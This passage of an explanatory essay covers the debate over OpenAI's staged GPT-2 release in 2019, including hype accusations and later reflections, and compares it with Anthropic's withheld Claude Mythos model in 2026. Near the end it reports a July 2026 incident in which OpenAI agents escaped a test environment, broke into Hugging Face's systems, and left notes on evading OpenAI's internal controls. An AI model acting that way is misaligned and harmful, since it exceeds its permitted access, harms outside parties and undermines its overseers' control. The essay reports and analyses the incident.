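The argument that copying makes any delay futile was stronger against the last stage of the release than against the policy as a whole. The obvious reply is that some groups could have published copies but waited. Salesforce researchers went further than this argument, claiming that scientists could not be expected to regulate themselves. Shevlane points out that their claim is nearly circular when the people making it are also deciding whether to release a model.

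The remaining argument for the delay is that researchers should practise caution early, and it persuaded Leahy. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, made much the same argument in February. He was unsure whether GPT-2 deserved such caution, but he thought that some research would eventually be dangerous and that the field needed standards before then. He proposed a workshop to discuss them and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before publishing.

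Zhang worried that practising caution early could do harm, because other laboratories might copy OpenAI's secrecy where there was no danger, and researchers would lose the ability to check and build on one another's work. The argument for early norms doesn't establish how much of that loss is acceptable, so it needs an outside limit, such as a fixed date or an independent review.

The practice had mixed results. Leahy's change of mind shows that a good argument could persuade someone, but it took two long conversations to persuade one student, whose model didn't perform well. Neither the Brown students nor the Salesforce team consulted OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. The students had written to some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but received no reply. Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI and worked through their questions about possible harm, then published,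 though the staff had not recommended doing so.

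## The charge of hype and later judgements

In her August article, Hao mentioned people who dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt, but she didn't name any. Several had said so publicly in February. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia and taught at Caltech, accused OpenAI of clickbait for claiming that its model was too dangerous to release. Within days, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the quarrel in a blog post, which Zeus News reproduces. He also asked why GPT-2 was news at all.

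### The accusation

Lipton had taken the danger seriously since 2015, when he trained a program to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He also thought GPT-2 was good work, but the sort of advance that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might make within a month or two. He therefore couldn't see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it, or why nearly every news site was covering it.

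Lipton held OpenAI partly responsible. He thought it habitually used its blog to publicize immature work and played up the safety angle. For example, it had once got into the *New York Times* with the finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal will behave in ways its makers dislike, which he thought unsurprising. He also blamed the news business, in which hurried journalists have a guaranteed audience for AI stories and take them from the blogs of famous laboratories.

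One of Lipton's readers, who directed a centre for communication and health at Northwestern University, replied that they had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s yet had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. This was a good answer, because what specialists regarded as routine was news to nearly everybody else. That justifies reporting on GPT-2, though hardly the *Guardian*'s headline, "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse".

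Matt Gardner, a language researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to how OpenAI announced the model. According to the technology site The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed information to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

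Such embargoes are common, and this one explains why the big stories appeared together on 14 February. Lipton took that timing as a sign that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage. The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it invented the danger to get it. Showing the model to journalists first had a drawback, though, because journalists need independent experts to judge whether a result is new or dangerous, and if Gardner was right, hardly any of those experts had tried the full model.

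The headlines also presented a worry as an established fact. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", whereas OpenAI had written of its "concerns about malicious applications" and admitted that it might be making the wrong decision. OpenAI later said it had never meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous, and that it was worried about text generators in general. The Next Web put much of the blame on the email, which was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models, two subjects that journalists predictably combined.

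The site also blamed headline writers, though The Next Web later used the same phrase, "too dangerous to release", in one of its own headlines. By 2026 some accounts, including The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, presented the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration.

Jack Clark, who had managed OpenAI's communications before becoming its policy director, answered Anandkumar on Twitter. He said OpenAI feared that people would use the technology to impersonate others and fabricate news. On 15 February he added that OpenAI partly wanted to start a conversation about better approaches, including how to assess a risk that only testing a model can reveal, and who should do the testing. These were fair questions, but they made the decision to brief journalists first look odder, since researchers were the obvious people to help answer them.

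Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could potentially spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The joke doesn't address OpenAI's concern that GPT-2 could make fake news cheaper to produce.

### What OpenAI's staff said later

Shevlane's anonymous interviews with OpenAI staff suggest that the worry was real. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled colleagues trying out the model during 2018 and wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text", the written equivalent of faked video. Some people told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become. Cameron posted samples for colleagues, noting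 how many attempts each had taken to avoid overstating the model's ability, and thought that this alarmed them even more.

Cameron also described withholding the model as "a symbolic thing", and a member of the policy team agreed that it was partly symbolic. OpenAI employees had helped write a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. One of them told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easy and acting was harder. GPT-2 gave them the chance to act. Cameron expected outsiders to treat the decision as a joke, but thought that if the field didn't start changing its habits then, it wouldn't be ready five years later, when it would matter a great deal.

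Google's work gave OpenAI a further motive. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the uses they found exciting. Cameron and others at OpenAI were sure that Google would not try an unusual release policy, and they wanted to frame the subject before other laboratories started talking about it.

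These are recollections by people with a reason to defend the decision. But Cameron volunteered two motives that critics could have used against OpenAI, which makes the account more believable. The motives also make the hype charge harder to settle, because a laboratory that wants to set an example and frame a subject needs attention. Anandkumar and Gardner were probably right that OpenAI sought attention, but that doesn't mean the staff were only pretending to worry.

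### Why a warning sounded like a boast

Even a sincere warning would probably have annoyed many researchers. Shevlane explains that a laboratory can justify withholding a model only if the model can do something new, because withholding what everybody already has would achieve little. Researchers also earn scientific credit for creating new and powerful abilities, so when OpenAI described GPT-2 as a new risk, many researchers took it to be claiming a breakthrough.

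They were especially sensitive to such claims because progress in AI usually comes from small improvements spread over many papers. University researchers already felt that company laboratories were better at marketing their work and received more than their share of citations. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now".

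The need to identify something new also narrowed the discussion of harm. Shevlane points out that large language models could help someone monitor other people's writing automatically. Google's earlier model BERT was about as useful for that, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference. OpenAI concentrated on fake text because GPT-2 was clearly better than other models at producing it. This was a sensible way to decide what to withhold, but a poor way to judge which uses of language models would do the most harm.

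### Hao's profile of OpenAI

In February 2020 Hao published a profile of OpenAI, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*. She drew on nearly three dozen interviews and a three-day visit to its office in August 2019, the same month as her second GPT-2 article. In the opening, which Figueroa (2020) reposted on a blog, she attributed OpenAI's reputation partly to "its consistency in producing headline-grabbing research".

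The profile was much harsher than her August article. *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (The Next Web, 2020) quotes her as finding "a misalignment" between OpenAI's public ideals and its conduct behind closed doors, and describing the company as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image" and keeping its employees loyal. She did not dismiss its mission, however. She wrote that most of its breakthroughs had come from applying far more computing power to techniques from other laboratories, much as she had explained GPT-2 a year earlier.

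According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary in the AI newsletter The Batch, Hao reported critics' complaint that OpenAI had overdramatised the danger of GPT-2. The summary includes a similar suspicion that OpenAI used a financial restriction as advertising. When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and critics called the cap a ploy to raise exaggerated expectations.

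OpenAI sometimes made very confident claims. When it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it said the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", not one they hoped would do so. One reader who discussed Hao's profile online had been offended by the GPT-2 decision and suspected a stunt to attract investors. The reader then tried hard to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but after reading the profile still wasn't sure the suspicion had been wrong. The timing makes such suspicions understandable, but OpenAI could have cared a great deal about its image and still believed its own warnings.

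Some readers thought Hao had been unfair. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association for AI research, had himself criticised OpenAI, but he thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece and revealed nothing to justify it. Others replied that an organisation called OpenAI should expect people to demand openness from it. Hao later wrote a book about the company, *Empire of AI* (2025).

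### Clark's second thoughts

Clark left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. In *Import AI 375* (2024), an issue of his newsletter, he asked what OpenAI had got right about GPT-2. He wrote that all the misuses it had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems, and that so far they had mattered less than he had expected. In February 2019 he had thought the technology might be ready for propaganda in a year or two. The most disruptive use, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, was one OpenAI hadn't listed.

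Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged the timing partly because it was wrong about who would misuse the technology. Its staff had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with it, but very few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, have OpenAI's skills. Annoying and disruptive uses spread once products such as ChatGPT made language models easy to use. If he is right, the later release of a model with a chat interface did more to spread misuse than the publication of GPT-2's weights.

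He also accepted that OpenAI had offered too little evidence. It had warned that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but had not tested whether they could. The comparison of machine-written news with real news was more helpful because it gave people a result to discuss.

Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies than publishing it would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He may be partly right, since the teams behind Grover and OpenGPT-2 had first wanted to study OpenAI's model. But even if publishing GPT-2 immediately had led to fewer copies, that would not have protected anyone, because the original would have been available to everyone.

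Clark's last argument was about cost. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and put the cost in 2024 at about $250, which is 200 times less. He doubled both figures to be cautious. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, thought that about $20 would be enough. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so quickly. This is a strong argument against trying to keep such a model secret for good, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay, since a steady 200-fold fall over five years would cut the cost by only slightly more than half in that time.

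The experience also left Clark doubtful about licences for AI developers and other strict rules that rest on a confident forecast of danger, though he still wanted governments to measure AI's progress and effects, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019. There is good reason to believe him about the timing, since he was admitting his own mistake. His views on regulation warrant more caution because such licences would have applied to his own company.

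### The comparison with the models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and repair flaws first. The Decoder compared this with the staged release of GPT-2 and noted that Clark was now Anthropic's head of public benefit.

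Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos also drew nearly the same accusation of hype that Lipton had made about GPT-2. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones and that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work. "I feel that we were played", he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

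By this time, claims of danger could also attract a lot of money. In *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, Ingram quoted the financial columnist Matt Levine, who joked that Sam Altman had raised OpenAI's valuation to $150 billion by saying that nobody should let the company build its product.

But Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had listed misuses it could imagine, whereas Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws that its model had found. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model also wrote a working attack, without human help, for a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. It produced 181 working attacks in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

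The figures come from Anthropic, but a programmer can check whether a flaw exists, which nobody could do with a forecast about propaganda. Outside the company, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had also noticed a change. He said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been obviously wrong or low quality until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected Anthropic's caution to prove justified this time.

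Responsible disclosure also suited Mythos better than GPT-2, because Mythos had found flaws in particular programs, which the programs' maintainers could fix before others had a similar model.

The comparison weakened further in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had waited for OpenAI in 2019 before releasing a larger model. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said it had reduced the usual safeguards because it believed the test was isolated from the internet.

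Even then, some people suspected a publicity stunt. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that OpenAI had explicitly told the model to act like a hacker, and that a weakness in the test environment had let it reach the internet. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, complained that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifted blame away from the people who had switched off the safeguards. Unlike Lipton, who in 2019 had thought OpenAI was exaggerating the importance of an ordinary model, Cools thought the company was understating its own part in a real attack.

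Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, disagreed about the word "rogue". He told Scientific American that the behaviour was "definitely rogue" in the sense that nobody had intended it, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He and Cools could both be right, since OpenAI chose the instructions and the safeguards but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued against dismissing the incident and cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's internal controls, apparently for later versions of itself.

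GPT-2 could do harm only if someone obtained and chose to misuse it, so OpenAI could hope to delay the harm by delaying the release. The July attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so withholding the model from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, though closer supervision might have. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, and Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School was surprised to learn that it hadn't been doing this already.
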